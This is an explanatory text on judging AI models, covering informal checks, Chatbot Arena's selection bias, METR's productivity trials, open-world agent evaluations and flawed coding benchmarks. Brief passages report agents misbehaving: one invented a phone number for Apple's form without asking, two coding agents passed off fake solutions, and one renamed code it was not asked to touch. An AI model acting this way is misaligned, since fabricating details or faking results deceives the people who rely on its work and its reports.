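3. The program discards any scale on which the judges barely agree or the models barely differ. It measures the difference by the average score. If A is friendlier in 60 pairs out of 100, less friendly in 20 and about the same in 20, the average is 0.4.
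4. A simple statistical model uses the remaining scales to predict which model wrote each answer and which answer the user preferred.
5. GPT-4o studies the pairs whose writers the statistical model got wrong, proposes new scales, and the process repeats.

Compared with GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, Llama was friendlier and funnier, used more formatting and examples, and commented less on ethics. Arena voters tended to like all of these traits. But humorous and emotional responses tended to get more votes on writing prompts and fewer on scientific and technical ones, where voters cared more about careful reasoning.

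VibeCheck's scales identified which model had written an answer 80% of the time but predicted the user's choice only 61% of the time, when guessing would get about 50%. A general list of ten qualities, which GPT-4o had written as a baseline, identified the model less often (72%) but predicted users' choices equally well. VibeCheck's scales therefore described the differences between the models better than the general list did.

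In a separate test, Dunlap and colleagues compared VibeCheck's findings with those of 200 people who had looked for differences between ChatGPT's answers and human ones. VibeCheck found most of the same differences but missed that ChatGPT sometimes made up facts, which many users would care about more than its tone. Dunlap and colleagues also warn that people who seem to prefer "engaging" answers may actually prefer accurate ones, and that running the program again can produce different scales. The models they studied are long out of date, but the method doesn't depend on them.

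### The dispute over Chatbot Arena

As the leaderboard became influential, companies had more reason to seek a high rank. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined records of about two million votes on 243 models and found that Arena had let a few companies test many versions of a model privately and publish only the one they chose. Meta had 27 private versions on the site in the run-up to Llama 4.

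Publishing only the best of several scores favours lucky ones, just as reporting only the best result from 20 prompts does. Singh and colleagues showed this by secretly entering two copies of the same model, Aya-Vision-8B, on the leaderboard. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points either way, so chance could easily produce a 17-point gap. A company that published only the higher score would gain several places without improving its model.

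With that margin of error, the luckiest of 27 equally good versions would on average score about 20 points too high. Real differences between versions can raise the top score further. Singh and colleagues also entered two versions of a larger model, which scored 1,059 and 1,097. They simulated the gain from testing many versions, but report it inconsistently, as about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another. The evidence that testing more versions raises the top score is much stronger than the evidence for how much it does.

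Singh and colleagues also objected to unequal access to data. Companies whose models appear in more votes see more of the prompts that visitors type. The researchers estimated that OpenAI and Google had each received about a fifth of all Arena data, while 83 open-weight models (models whose files anyone can download) had together received about 30%. In one experiment, increasing the share of Arena data in a model's training mixture from zero to 70% raised its win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from Arena prompts, from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. A company with more of this data could therefore climb the leaderboard without making its model much better at anything else.

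Several of the researchers work for Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard. They disclosed this and said they began the study after noticing that Arena showed voters one of their own models unusually rarely. *The Leaderboard Illusion* later appeared at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference.

LMArena, the company that runs the site, said in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that it was grateful for the feedback and planned improvements, but that the critique contained several incorrect claims. According to The Decoder, it stressed that it ranks only the model a company releases, and it disputed that entering several versions automatically gives an advantage. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, replied that this missed the point, because letting a company enter dozens of versions and release the one with the highest score encourages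 it to optimize for the score.

Arena, as the company now calls itself, also argued that any selection bias disappears quickly as new votes come in. It promised to say publicly that all companies may test several versions before release, and to show which models it has retired. If a company had tested more than 10 versions at once, Arena would label the released model's score "provisional" until the model had received 2,000 new votes.

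New votes correct for luck gradually. If Arena kept 2,000 lucky votes in the calculation and added 2,000 new ones, about half of the error would remain. The rule would also not cover a company that tested exactly 10 versions. The best of those would still score about 15 points too high on average by chance.

More votes would not remove the other advantage. If one of 27 versions suits Arena voters best, perhaps because it is chattier, it will keep winning, and its score will accurately reflect what those voters like. Whether that is a fault depends on what someone wants from the ranking. A company building a chatbot for the general public may want to know which version a crowd enjoys, but the engineer who wants her bugs fixed has no reason to think the crowd's favourite will fix them best.

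Arena's promised changes date from 2025. Anyone using one of its scores today should check how many votes the model has collected since its release, and whether the version on the leaderboard is the one customers can buy. Singh and colleagues found no guarantee that the two were the same.

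## What an informal check can and cannot show

A vote on Arena shows that one visitor liked one answer better than another. People often use informal checks to support much bigger claims, for example that a model is unreliable, that it would never leak a password or that it makes programmers faster. Some claims need only one good observation, but no informal check can establish others.

### Four claims

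After her week with the coding agent, the engineer could tell her colleagues that it can rename things nobody asked it to touch. One verified case is enough to show this, even if the agent never does it again. To verify the case, she needs the record of what changed, the instructions she gave, and some assurance that the change was made by the agent and not by a formatting tool that runs whenever she saves a file.

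Six bugs are too few to show how often the agent does this. If it happened on three of them, the true rate for similar bugs could be anywhere from about 12% to 88%, so she can conclude little more than that the problem isn't very rare in work like hers. A flaw that appears once in 100 uses will usually not appear in 20, so a few trials reliably detect only common behaviour.

An informal check can't show that the agent never deletes a file it should have kept, even if she has never seen it do so. She has watched only a few runs, and the agent met only the situations that came up that week or that she thought to try. Even thousands of clean runs would only put an upper limit on the failure rate.

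Finally, she could say that she prefers her old tool. This claim is about her, so her judgement is direct evidence for it, and no benchmark could prove her wrong. Van der Maden and colleagues interviewed a practitioner who had tried out a chatbot on a varied group of people, and a young Black woman in the group found it patronising. The practitioner's team hadn't found it patronising, but they accepted that she did and that they had to do something about it. They couldn't tell from her reaction how many other users would feel the same.

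People usually have reasons for their preferences, and those reasons can be mistaken. If the engineer says she prefers her old tool because it is faster, she is reporting a preference and also claiming that the tool saves her time.

### How much a complaint is worth

Sometimes a tester can't point to a verified case and only feels that something is wrong, as some of OpenAI's testers did about an update to GPT-4o in 2025. Her unease is still evidence. Its strength depends on how much more often she complains about flawed models than about sound ones:

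likelihood ratio = P(complaint if the model is flawed) / P(complaint if the model is sound).

Suppose that 5% of a company's model updates have a serious flaw, and that an experienced tester complains about 60% of the flawed updates and 20% of the sound ones. Her complaints then have a likelihood ratio of 3. Before she tries a new update, the odds that it is flawed are 5 to 95, or 1 to 19. If she complains, the odds triple to 3 to 19, so the probability of a flaw is 3/22, or about 14%.

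Counting cases gives the same answer. Out of 1,000 updates, 50 are flawed, and she complains about 30 of them. She also complains about 190 of the 950 sound ones. Of her 220 complaints, 30 are about flawed updates, which is 14%.

Her complaint has nearly tripled the probability of a serious flaw, from 5% to 14%, but the update is still probably sound. For most companies, a 14% chance would justify another day of testing, though perhaps not cancelling the release. The company would learn less from her silence, which would lower the probability from 5% to about 2.6%, because she misses 40% of flawed updates.

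If a second tester with the same record complained independently, the probability would rise to 32%, and a third would raise it to 59%. But if the second tester had heard the first one complain and went looking for the same fault, her complaint would add little evidence.

### What makes an impression stronger or weaker

The company can estimate a tester's likelihood ratio only if it keeps a record of her earlier verdicts. It should record each verdict before anyone knows how the model turned out, because people tend to remember the times they were right. A tester who complains about every update has a ratio of 1, however expert she is, so the company learns nothing from her complaints.

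It also matters whether she fixed her prompts in advance. Suppose a sound model answers 5% of prompts badly and a flawed one 15%. If she chose a single prompt beforehand, a bad answer is three times as likely from the flawed model, a likelihood ratio of 3. But if someone tries 50 prompts and posts the worst answer online, he will find at least one bad answer 92% of the time with a sound model and almost always with a flawed one. The ratio is then only about 1.1, which would raise a 5% probability that the model is flawed to 5.4%. Readers who see the post usually don't know how many prompts he tried. The same problem affects the brilliant answers that a model's admirers share.

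Hype and disappointment both make testers less independent, because they have all read the same opinions before they start. Sean Goedecke, in *Why it takes months to tell if new AI models are good*, recalls that the mood was very negative when OpenAI launched GPT-5. Three months later, he was using its coding version for most of his agent work.

Testers can reduce this influence by comparing models blind. *Giving your AI a Job Interview* describes a large test by OpenAI in which experts graded professional work without knowing whether a person or an AI had produced it, spending more than an hour on each question. In a much quicker version, a colleague gives the tester answers from two models in random order, without the models' names. This works less well if the tester can recognise a model by its style.

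Style can also mislead a tester who doesn't know which model she is reading. Goedecke says he would struggle to see a model as very smart if it talked like GPT-4o, although a smart model could in principle talk that way. He doesn't rule out that people can sense a model's ability by using it, but he thinks they could easily fool themselves.

Adding more testers doesn't help much if each looks for something different. *Human evals are outsourced vibe checks* suggests that a company's technical leads review a sample of their human evaluators' judgements together, and predicts that the leads will disagree with the evaluators and with each other. It advises teams to collect a few dozen representative inputs and write down the properties they want in the outputs, rather than write model answers, which soon go out of date. If two testers with the same list both complain that a summary left out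 the main point, they are at least reporting the same fault.

### Programmers who misjudged their own speed

Many informal checks end with a claim about productivity. METR tested such claims in a randomised trial in early 2025, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). METR recruited 16 programmers who regularly contributed to large open-source projects. On average, they had worked on their project for five years, and it contained more than a million lines of code.

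The programmers listed real jobs that needed doing, such as fixing bugs and adding features. They completed 246, which took about two hours each on average. Before each job, the programmer forecast how long it would take with and without AI. In nearly all cases, a simulated coin toss then determined whether AI was allowed for that job. When it was, the programmers mostly used Cursor Pro, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

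The researchers estimated

S = E[time with AI allowed] / E[time with AI disallowed] − 1,

where E means the expected, or average, time. A negative S means that AI saved time. They also asked the programmers at the end how much AI had helped, and asked outside experts to predict the result.

| | Change in time when AI was allowed |
|---|---|
| Forecast by 34 economics experts | −39% |
| Forecast by 54 machine-learning experts | −38% |
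| Programmers' forecast | −24% |
| Programmers' belief afterwards | −20% |
| Measured | +19% |

A job that would have taken 100 minutes without AI took 119 minutes with it, and the programmers believed it had taken 80. The raw slowdown was 34%, but the jobs done with AI happened to be slightly harder, judging by the programmers' own forecasts, and the 19% figure adjusts for this.

The measured times also came from the programmers, who logged how long they spent on each job. Their forecasts separated long jobs from short ones reasonably well, with a correlation of about 0.6 between forecast and actual times. But the programmers misjudged the effect of AI, which none of them could observe directly because nobody did the same job both with and without it. They had to imagine how long the job would otherwise have taken.

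The trial doesn't show why the programmers were so optimistic, as Nate Rush, who helped run it, said in an interview for Davison's *Does AI really make coding faster?*. One possibility is that the work felt easier. Some programmers said that using AI took less effort, but Becker and colleagues could not tell whether the programmers were trading speed for ease. Screen recordings show that with AI, they spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting for the AI and reviewing what it wrote.

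These were experienced professionals who had used AI on real work for many hours, and on average they were wrong about whether it had saved them time. That is a good reason to distrust anyone's untimed impression of their own speed-up. The same applies to the engineer, who says that checking the agent's changes takes longer than writing them herself would have, but never timed either.

The trial does not show that AI slows programmers down in general. It had only 16 participants, and METR gives a confidence interval of 2% to 39% for the slowdown. The setting was also unusually hard for AI, because the programmers knew their projects extremely well and the projects were large, with high standards and many unwritten rules. Becker and colleagues say their results are compatible with large speed-ups on small new projects or in unfamiliar code. The tools used in the trial are now out of date.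 The trial also does not show that people misjudge everything about a model. Programmers can tell whether they find an explanation clear without imagining an alternative.

### Why the trial was hard to repeat

METR began a larger trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) report in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that the trial ran into trouble because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks to avoid the risk of having to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI but 20 without it. The trial was therefore missing the people and tasks that AI probably helped most. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made this worse.

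For the ten programmers who had been in the first trial, METR (2026) estimated that AI cut the time per task by 18%, with an interval from a 38% cut to a 9% increase. For the new recruits, it estimated a 4% cut, with an interval from a 15% cut to a 9% increase. Both intervals include no effect. METR thinks AI probably speeds these programmers up more than it did in early 2025, and that the true effect is probably larger than its estimates, but it calls its data very weak evidence about how much larger. Some participants ran several agents at once or did other work while they waited, which made the time they spent on a task hard to define.

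In May 2026, METR knew of only one study that had compared beliefs about AI's effect on productivity with measurements of the same people, its own trial from 2025. Nobody knows whether the gap between belief and measurement has since narrowed. The first trial does not prove that AI still slows experts down, nor does the second show that people's impressions were right all along.

METR (2026) also surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. But when asked how much more value they produced, respondents gave median answers between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the wording. Speed and value can differ because people use AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped. A researcher might build an interactive display of her data in an hour instead of a week, though her project hardly needs one. Someone who judges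 AI only by how much faster she works will probably overestimate its value to her.

METR examined seven respondents who claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. Two of them had public results from their work, and METR was confident that both had exaggerated. METR's own staff reported smaller gains than any other group. METR leans towards thinking that the staff knew about the 2025 trial and corrected for it, though they may have corrected too much.

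A programmer may correctly judge that AI helps her write code faster, yet miss the extra time her colleagues spend checking it. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) studied records of software work at 718 firms. AI assistants and agents both raised coding productivity, but the amount of software the firms produced did not increase as much. With agents, code review became a bottleneck. Reviews took longer, and a larger share of changes needed revision.

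METR has since piloted a design that doesn't require anyone to give up AI. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), all participants worked on the same task, making a training script run faster, and METR randomly gave them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as people with Opus 4.6 got in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This is an early research note about one task, and it compares only two models, so it doesn't show how much either helps compared with no AI.

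### Open-world evaluations

METR made its evidence stronger by timing many tasks. Evaluators can also study a single case much more carefully than a casual tester would. In *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) argue for open-world evaluations, in which an agent attempts a long, realistic task once or a few times and people judge it by reading closely what it did. The task typically involves real users or services and would take a person days or weeks. People may step in when the agent meets an obstacle unrelated to the ability they are testing, such as a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. An evaluation can qualify without having all of these features. For example, Anthropic's project to have Claude write a C compiler (a program that turns C code into something a computer can run) counts even though it took place in a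 sealed test environment.

These checks use few cases partly because each one can be expensive. The compiler cost about $20,000. The buyer's test had 500 bugs, and 500 runs of a task at $1,000 each would cost half a million dollars. Unlike most benchmarks, these checks are also meant to show that something has become possible, and one success is enough for that. A success gives companies and governments some warning before the capability becomes cheap and common.

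In their first experiment, Kapoor and colleagues asked an agent to build a simple iPhone app and publish it in the App Store. They meant the programming to be easy and wanted to know whether the agent could handle the rest of the process, including security certificates, a privacy policy, Apple's forms and a review by people it did not control. The agent was Claude Opus 4.6 in a harness called OpenClaw, with its own virtual Mac and email account. After two dry runs that stopped short of submission, the agent took about 45 minutes to write a breathing-exercise app and submit it. Apple approved the app ten days later.

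People had to step in five times. Apple's rules or security measures caused three of the interventions, and a harness crash caused a fourth. Kapoor and colleagues blamed the agent only for the fifth, when it couldn't find login details they had already given it. They acknowledge that counting the crash as an infrastructure fault was a judgement call.

The agent also invented a phone number for Apple's form without asking anybody, which Kapoor and colleagues discovered later in the logs. The number of interventions is therefore a poor measure of how well an agent behaves, because an agent that makes up an answer needs less help than one that asks. The published app also had a sound switch that did nothing, and its store listing included a badly formatted screenshot. A benchmark that checked only whether Apple accepted the app would have recorded a complete success.

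The whole run cost $991. Building and submitting the app cost only $25, and nearly all the rest went on checking every five minutes whether Apple had replied. Partway through the wait, without being told to, the agent switched to a cheaper way of checking, which cut its running cost from $35 an hour to $3. Kapoor and colleagues warned Apple four weeks before they published, because a spammer could set up such an agent once and then submit apps in bulk.

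The testers had told the agent that this was a test and that they would count unnecessary requests for help. This matters little for a test of ability, since an agent that publishes an app has shown that it can, even if it knows it is being tested. But the testers suspect that the instruction encouraged the agent to invent the phone number. The invention therefore shows that the agent can make things up under this kind of pressure, but gives little evidence of how often it would do so in ordinary use.

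A single success is weak evidence of reliability, because an agent that manages the task only one time in 20 could still succeed on its first attempt. Kapoor and colleagues also say that these evaluations can't rank models, because one agent's results may vary more between runs than they differ from another agent's. An agent may find help online that wasn't there a year earlier, so results from different years aren't comparable either. And the logs of a long task can run to hundreds of millions of tokens, so even a careful reader may miss something.

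Human help can also make the result hard to interpret. In the essay version of their paper, Kapoor and colleagues describe a project in which two coding agents tried to train a language model to work as a general-purpose computer. Working alone, both agents failed and passed off fake solutions. One of them succeeded with guidance from people. Reporting that success without mentioning the guidance would have been badly misleading.

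Kapoor and colleagues recommend that evaluators:

- say what ability they are testing and what a success would imply;
- record when, why and how people stepped in;
- analyse the logs and publish them;
- monitor the agent as it works, perhaps with a second agent that flags anything odd;
- do dry runs first;
- report the cost.

The reactions to Anthropic's compiler show why the first of these matters. Admirers saw months of expert work done in days, while critics saw a compiler well below professional standards. Both were right, and they might have argued less if Anthropic had said in advance whether it was testing the speed of the work or the quality of the compiler. Most of this advice also suits an ordinary informal check. The engineer could easily write down what she wanted to find out, keep the agent's logs and note each time she had to intervene.

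### Could better tests replace informal checks?

People disagree about whether evaluation will always need informal checks. Van der Maden and colleagues call them necessary adaptations to the way language models behave, partly because product teams use general-purpose models for jobs they weren't designed for. On this view, someone would still need to judge the output even with a better metric.

Others see informal checks as temporary. Van der Maden and colleagues cite an earlier study in which Zhou and colleagues described people who evaluate generated text as being in an "in-between phase" until better metrics arrive. In the blog post *vibe checks are all you need*, a practitioner accepts informal checks for now and expects the industry to move slowly towards something better, though not to a perfect solution.

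Van der Maden and colleagues note that practitioners relied on manual checks both before and after the boom in language models, at Microsoft and in tiny firms. This fits their view, but practitioners would also do this if good tests were simply expensive and slow to develop. Many of the interviewees also wanted to make their checks more formal, which they would have less reason to do if they thought informal checks were enough.

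Formal metrics can also be hard to act on. One interviewee's team measured whether a chatbot's answers were grounded in the documents it had retrieved. When she asked what the team would do about a score of 0.5, or whether they would ever withdraw the product over a bad score, nobody would answer. Similarly, the team whose chatbot seemed patronising knew that something was wrong but not whether to change the tone, the length of the answers or the instructions. Seventeen of the 19 interviewees struggled to turn results into improvements, so the problem affects both formal and informal evaluation.

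For claims about frequency or speed, the evidence favours proper measurement. The programmers in METR's first trial had plenty of experience with AI, yet a guess of no effect would have been much closer to the measured result than their impressions were. But METR's second trial shows that a good measurement can become unreliable within a year, once people change how they work. Someone also has to notice a problem before anyone can design a test for it. Kapoor and colleagues had no metric for invented phone numbers, and the buyer had none for unwanted renaming. As long as new models keep behaving in new ways, people will need to examine that behaviour without a scoring rule. When the question is whether someone likes a product, a metric can only predict that person's judgement.

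Goedecke rejects both quick checks and benchmarks. He argues that companies release a model only once they can point to benchmarks on which it beats its competitors, so strong scores at launch carry no information (in the terms used above, their likelihood ratio is 1). He says quick checks fail because some strong models get trick questions wrong and many weak ones now get them right. If one model draws a pelican with its feet on the pedals of a bicycle and another adds spokes to the wheels, it is hard to say which model is better. He thinks the only good test is to give the model problems from one's own work, which takes so long that nobody knows how good a model is when it comes out.

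His criticism of benchmarks applies best to the scores that companies choose for their own announcements. It applies much less to a private test like the buyer's 500 bugs, which no company could have selected or trained for. He is right that quick checks are a poor way to rank strong models, but a quick check can still show that a model is capable of a particular mistake.

Using a model for extended real work doesn't fully solve the problem either. METR's programmers were doing real work, and it did not correct their beliefs about speed. Goedecke himself points out that he would lose at chess to programs from the early 1980s, so if he judged by playing them, all later programs would seem equally strong to him. Similarly, a user may be unable to tell which of two models is better once both are better than she is, however long she uses them.

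Unlike METR's programmers, Goedecke often gives an agent a task while he works on it himself, so he can compare the two solutions. If the engineer did this with 20 bugs, and timed how long she took to fix each one and to check the agent's fix, she would no longer have to guess how long each bug would have taken without the agent.

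## What capability benchmarks say about real use

Timing 20 bugs by hand would teach the engineer a lot about one agent, but she would have to do it again when the next version came out. A benchmark takes longer to build, but anyone can then run it on every new model.

### What benchmarks do well

A program can score all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. As METR's *Research Update* (2025) points out, automated tests are fast and reusable, and nobody has to read the code. Each extra task takes little work to score, so the sample can be large enough to detect differences that an informal check would miss. A fixed set of tasks also lets testers track progress over time. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research nonprofit, does this with SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor that has 731 public tasks in four programming languages. According to CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, every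 model gets the same setup to keep the comparison fair.

A fixed test is also good at catching regressions, which are tasks that a new version does worse than the old one. Suppose a developer's new version fixes 15 bugs that the old one failed on, but fails on 40 that the old one fixed. On a test of 500 bugs, its score drops by only five percentage points. But if the two versions were equally good, each of those 55 bugs would be equally likely to favor either version, and a split as uneven as 40 to 15 would happen only about once in 1,000 tests. The developer can also look for the cause by examining the 40 bugs.

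People rarely repeat each other's tests. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) analysed more than 100,000 published results for 5,816 models in *Evaluation Cards*. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a score. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than 5% in about half the cases. Most results (96.5%) also lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test, such as the prompt template.

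### From a higher score to a better tool

Suppose the buyer reads that one coding agent scores 80% on a public benchmark and another 74%. To conclude that the first will serve his firm better, he has to make much the same inferences as with his own 500 bugs, but with more assumptions:

1. It scored higher, so it solved more of the tasks. This assumes that the scoring program accepts correct fixes and rejects wrong ones, and that neither model had seen the answers.
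2. It solved more of these tasks, so it is better at this kind of work. This assumes that the tasks represent the work and are hard enough to separate the two agents.
3. It passed more tests, so its fixes are better. This assumes that the tests check everything he cares about.
4. It will keep its lead in his firm. This assumes that his programmers will use it in a similar way, and that its developer didn't tune it to the benchmark.
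5. It is the better choice. This assumes that price, speed and security don't outweigh the lead.

The last inference depends on matters outside the benchmark. Researchers have found problems with all the others.

### Faulty tasks and leaked answers

OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 to fix an earlier benchmark. Three engineers reviewed each of 1,699 tasks, and OpenAI kept 500 that seemed sound. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on them in February 2026.

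OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and the audit found serious faults in 82 of the tasks (59.4%). In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests were too strict. For example, the tests for one task import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that isn't in the task description, so a correct fix that uses another name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things the description left out. For example, one task described a single bug, but its tests came from a change that fixed three bugs.

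OpenAI audited the tasks that were most likely to be faulty, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. The 82 faulty tasks are 16% of the 500, and there may be more among the 362 that OpenAI didn't audit. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, had earlier estimated that 5% to 10% of the tasks were faulty, partly because every task came from a change that the project's maintainers had accepted. Their acceptance shows that the original fix was good, but a model is given only the description, which may not say enough for anyone to write a fix that passes.

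OpenAI also looked for leaked answers by having GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash over 15 turns about each task. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. Gemini did so for one task when given only the task's ID. OpenAI published examples without a count, so they don't show how widespread the leaks were.

Leaks distort scores more when the tests are faulty. A model that has memorized the original code can name its function `get_annotation`, as the tests require, while an equally able model that has never seen the code will probably fail. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. Those tasks are worth 6.2 points on a 500-task benchmark. The best score had risen by slightly less than that in the previous six months, from 74.9% to 80.9%. At scores this high, a model could lead by a few points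 only because it had memorized the code.

The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* notes that OpenAI may have had a strategic reason to criticise the benchmark, since leaked answers can make its rivals look better. But OpenAI's evidence included leaked answers in its own model and specific faulty tasks that anyone can check.

Five months after recommending that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, OpenAI audited that benchmark too, in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as possibly broken. AI agents that could run the code investigated the flagged tasks, and a researcher made the final judgement that 200 were broken (27.4% of the benchmark). In a separate review, five engineers reviewed each flagged task and identified 249 as broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark was broken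 and withdrew its recommendation. The filter may have missed some broken tasks among the other 445.

The best score on SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. But if 27.4% to 34.1% of the tasks were broken, a model that solved every sound task would have scored only 66% to 73% from those tasks. To reach 80.3%, it would have needed another 8 to 14 points from broken ones. Some broken tasks are easy to pass because their tests are so weak that an incomplete fix is enough. This was the fault the engineers chose most often for 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks.

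Faulty tests can raise or lower scores, but they may leave the ranking unchanged if they affect all models equally. Leaked answers are more likely to change the ranking, because developers train their models on different data.

### When a benchmark becomes too easy

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so high that the benchmark can no longer distinguish between them. This can happen well below 100%. If no model could pass any of the 82 faulty tasks on SWE-bench Verified, the highest possible score would be 83.6%, less than three points above the record at the time of the audit.

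Overall scores don't show which questions have stopped being useful. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) uses two statistics from educational testing to find them. One is the share of models that answer a question correctly. The other is the question's discrimination, the correlation between how models do on that question and how they do on all the others. Discrimination is near zero when good and bad models are equally likely to get the question right, and negative when better models do worse on it, perhaps because the answer key is wrong.

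The paper applied these statistics to 1,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, a set of exam-style questions designed to be harder than its predecessor, MMLU. It used answers from 72 models released after June 2024. A substantial share of the questions had become very easy for these models. Such questions make the test look larger than it is. If two agents solve the same 400 of 500 tasks, only the other 100 can show a difference between them.

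People often keep using a benchmark after it is saturated. By 2023, RealToxicityPrompts could no longer distinguish between several versions of GPT, but researchers were still using it widely after 2024.

### What the questions cover

Branford and Kraft based much of their criticism of benchmarks on *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of 445 benchmarks. For the review, 29 experts read papers from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024 and recorded how each benchmark defined its subject, chose its tasks, scored the answers and supported its claims.

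Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. The makers of 12.3% took all their questions from whatever datasets were easily available, and the makers of another 27% took some that way. This can unintentionally bias a test. For example, some exams forbid calculators, so their authors choose numbers that keep the arithmetic simple. A model's score on such an exam wouldn't predict how well it handles large numbers.

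Only 16% of the benchmarks used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models, and 31.2% compared their results with a more realistic setting. The review leaves out benchmarks that companies published without peer review, and two experts coding the same paper agreed only moderately. Even so, these checks are missing often enough that a buyer shouldn't assume someone has tested whether a score predicts performance outside the benchmark.

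Bean and colleagues also examined GSM8K, a popular set of school maths problems. They concluded that it is generally a valid measure of how well models solve such problems. They were more doubtful that the score measures logical reasoning, since the problems also require reading comprehension and arithmetic.

A buyer can look at a benchmark's questions himself, but there are often thousands. Diddee, Yauney and colleagues (2026), in *BenchBrowser*, built a tool that finds the relevant ones. It works in four steps:

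1. The user describes a purpose in ordinary words, such as "programming in Go".
2. A language model writes three sample questions for that purpose, each in a different format.
3. The program searches about 70,000 questions from more than 20 benchmark suites for those closest in meaning to the samples.
4. Another language model removes the obviously irrelevant results.

When Diddee and colleagues searched for benchmark questions about writing a function in Python, a language model judged 87% of the results to be relevant. The figure was 48% for Rust, 29% for Java and 10% for Go. A firm that writes Go would learn little about its own work from a general programming score based on these questions. It might learn more from SWE-bench Pro, which includes Go.

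Diddee and colleagues also tested whether benchmarks for the same skill rank models in the same order. They ran eight models on a benchmark made for a purpose and on the questions that BenchBrowser had found for it. Then they compared the two rankings using Kendall's τ:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs.

Eight models make 28 pairs. If the rankings agree on 21 pairs and disagree on 7, τ is 0.5. Small sets of questions give unstable rankings, so the researchers also measured how well random samples of the same size from the original benchmark reproduced its full ranking.

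The models' rankings were similar for some purposes and partly reversed for others. Some of the best models on multiple-choice questions about Hinduism were among the worst on related questions that asked them to complete a text. The multiple-choice questions tested whether a model knew facts about particular gods, while the completion questions tested whether it could choose a sensible continuation.

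Ten language-technology practitioners rated the relevance of BenchBrowser's results and often disagreed about whether a question was fully or only partly relevant. For purposes that already had a specialised benchmark, their average rating was 0.58 out of 1, while the language model's average was 0.88. BenchBrowser is therefore better for finding questions to read than for calculating how well a benchmark covers a firm's work.

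### Fixes that pass the tests but fail review

Bean and colleagues found that 81.3% of benchmarks relied at least partly on exact matching, which counts an answer as correct only if it is identical to the reference answer. Coding benchmarks are more flexible because any code that passes the tests counts as correct. But the tests don't measure whether another programmer will understand the code.

METR has twice compared test results with human review. In one comparison, in 2025, it gave 18 tasks from its trial of experienced programmers to an agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The agent's code passed all the tests 38% of the time (plus or minus 19 percentage points). METR's staff then read 15 of the agent's proposed code changes and found that none was ready to add to the project. All 15 had at least three kinds of problem, such as missing documentation, too few new tests or bad formatting.

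A patch that needs more work can still be useful. METR estimated that finishing the four patches that had passed the tests would take 26 minutes on average, while the original programmers had taken 1.3 hours per task. But the tests came from the programmers' own solutions, so they wouldn't exist yet for a new bug and nobody could use them to pick out the good patches. The average repair time for all 15 patches was 42 minutes. These repair times are rough guesses by people who didn't maintain the projects. In a comment on *METR Research Update*, the version of the post on the forum LessWrong, a reader asked for a replication with another model, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet was notorious for ignoring what users wanted.

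For its second, larger study, *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR asked four maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified to review 296 patches by five models. (A PR, or pull request, is a request to merge a patch.) The patches covered 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, and the maintainers didn't know whether a person or an AI had written each patch.

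Maintainers are not perfectly consistent, so METR also gave them 47 human patches that the projects had really merged. They accepted only 68% of these. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68:

adjusted rate = share of the model's patches accepted / 0.68.

METR adjusted the acceptance rates to allow for the maintainers' inconsistency, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted would have an adjusted rate of 50%. On average, the adjusted rates were 24 percentage points lower than the benchmark scores, compared with 35 points before the adjustment. Even with the adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half the patches that passed the tests.

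| | 2025 study | 2026 study |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 18, from two projects | 95, from three projects |
| Models | 1 | 5 |
| Reviewers | METR staff | Four project maintainers |
| Human patches for comparison | No blind review | 47, reviewed blind |
| Result | None of 15 patches ready to merge | About half of passing patches rejected, after adjustment |

Some rejected patches didn't fix the bug or broke other code. Others worked but were badly written or ignored the project's standards. A buyer who compares models only by their test scores can't see these differences. Claude Opus 4, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced nearly the same number of patches that passed the tests (60, 61 and 63), but GPT-5's code quality was substantially worse than that of the Anthropic models.

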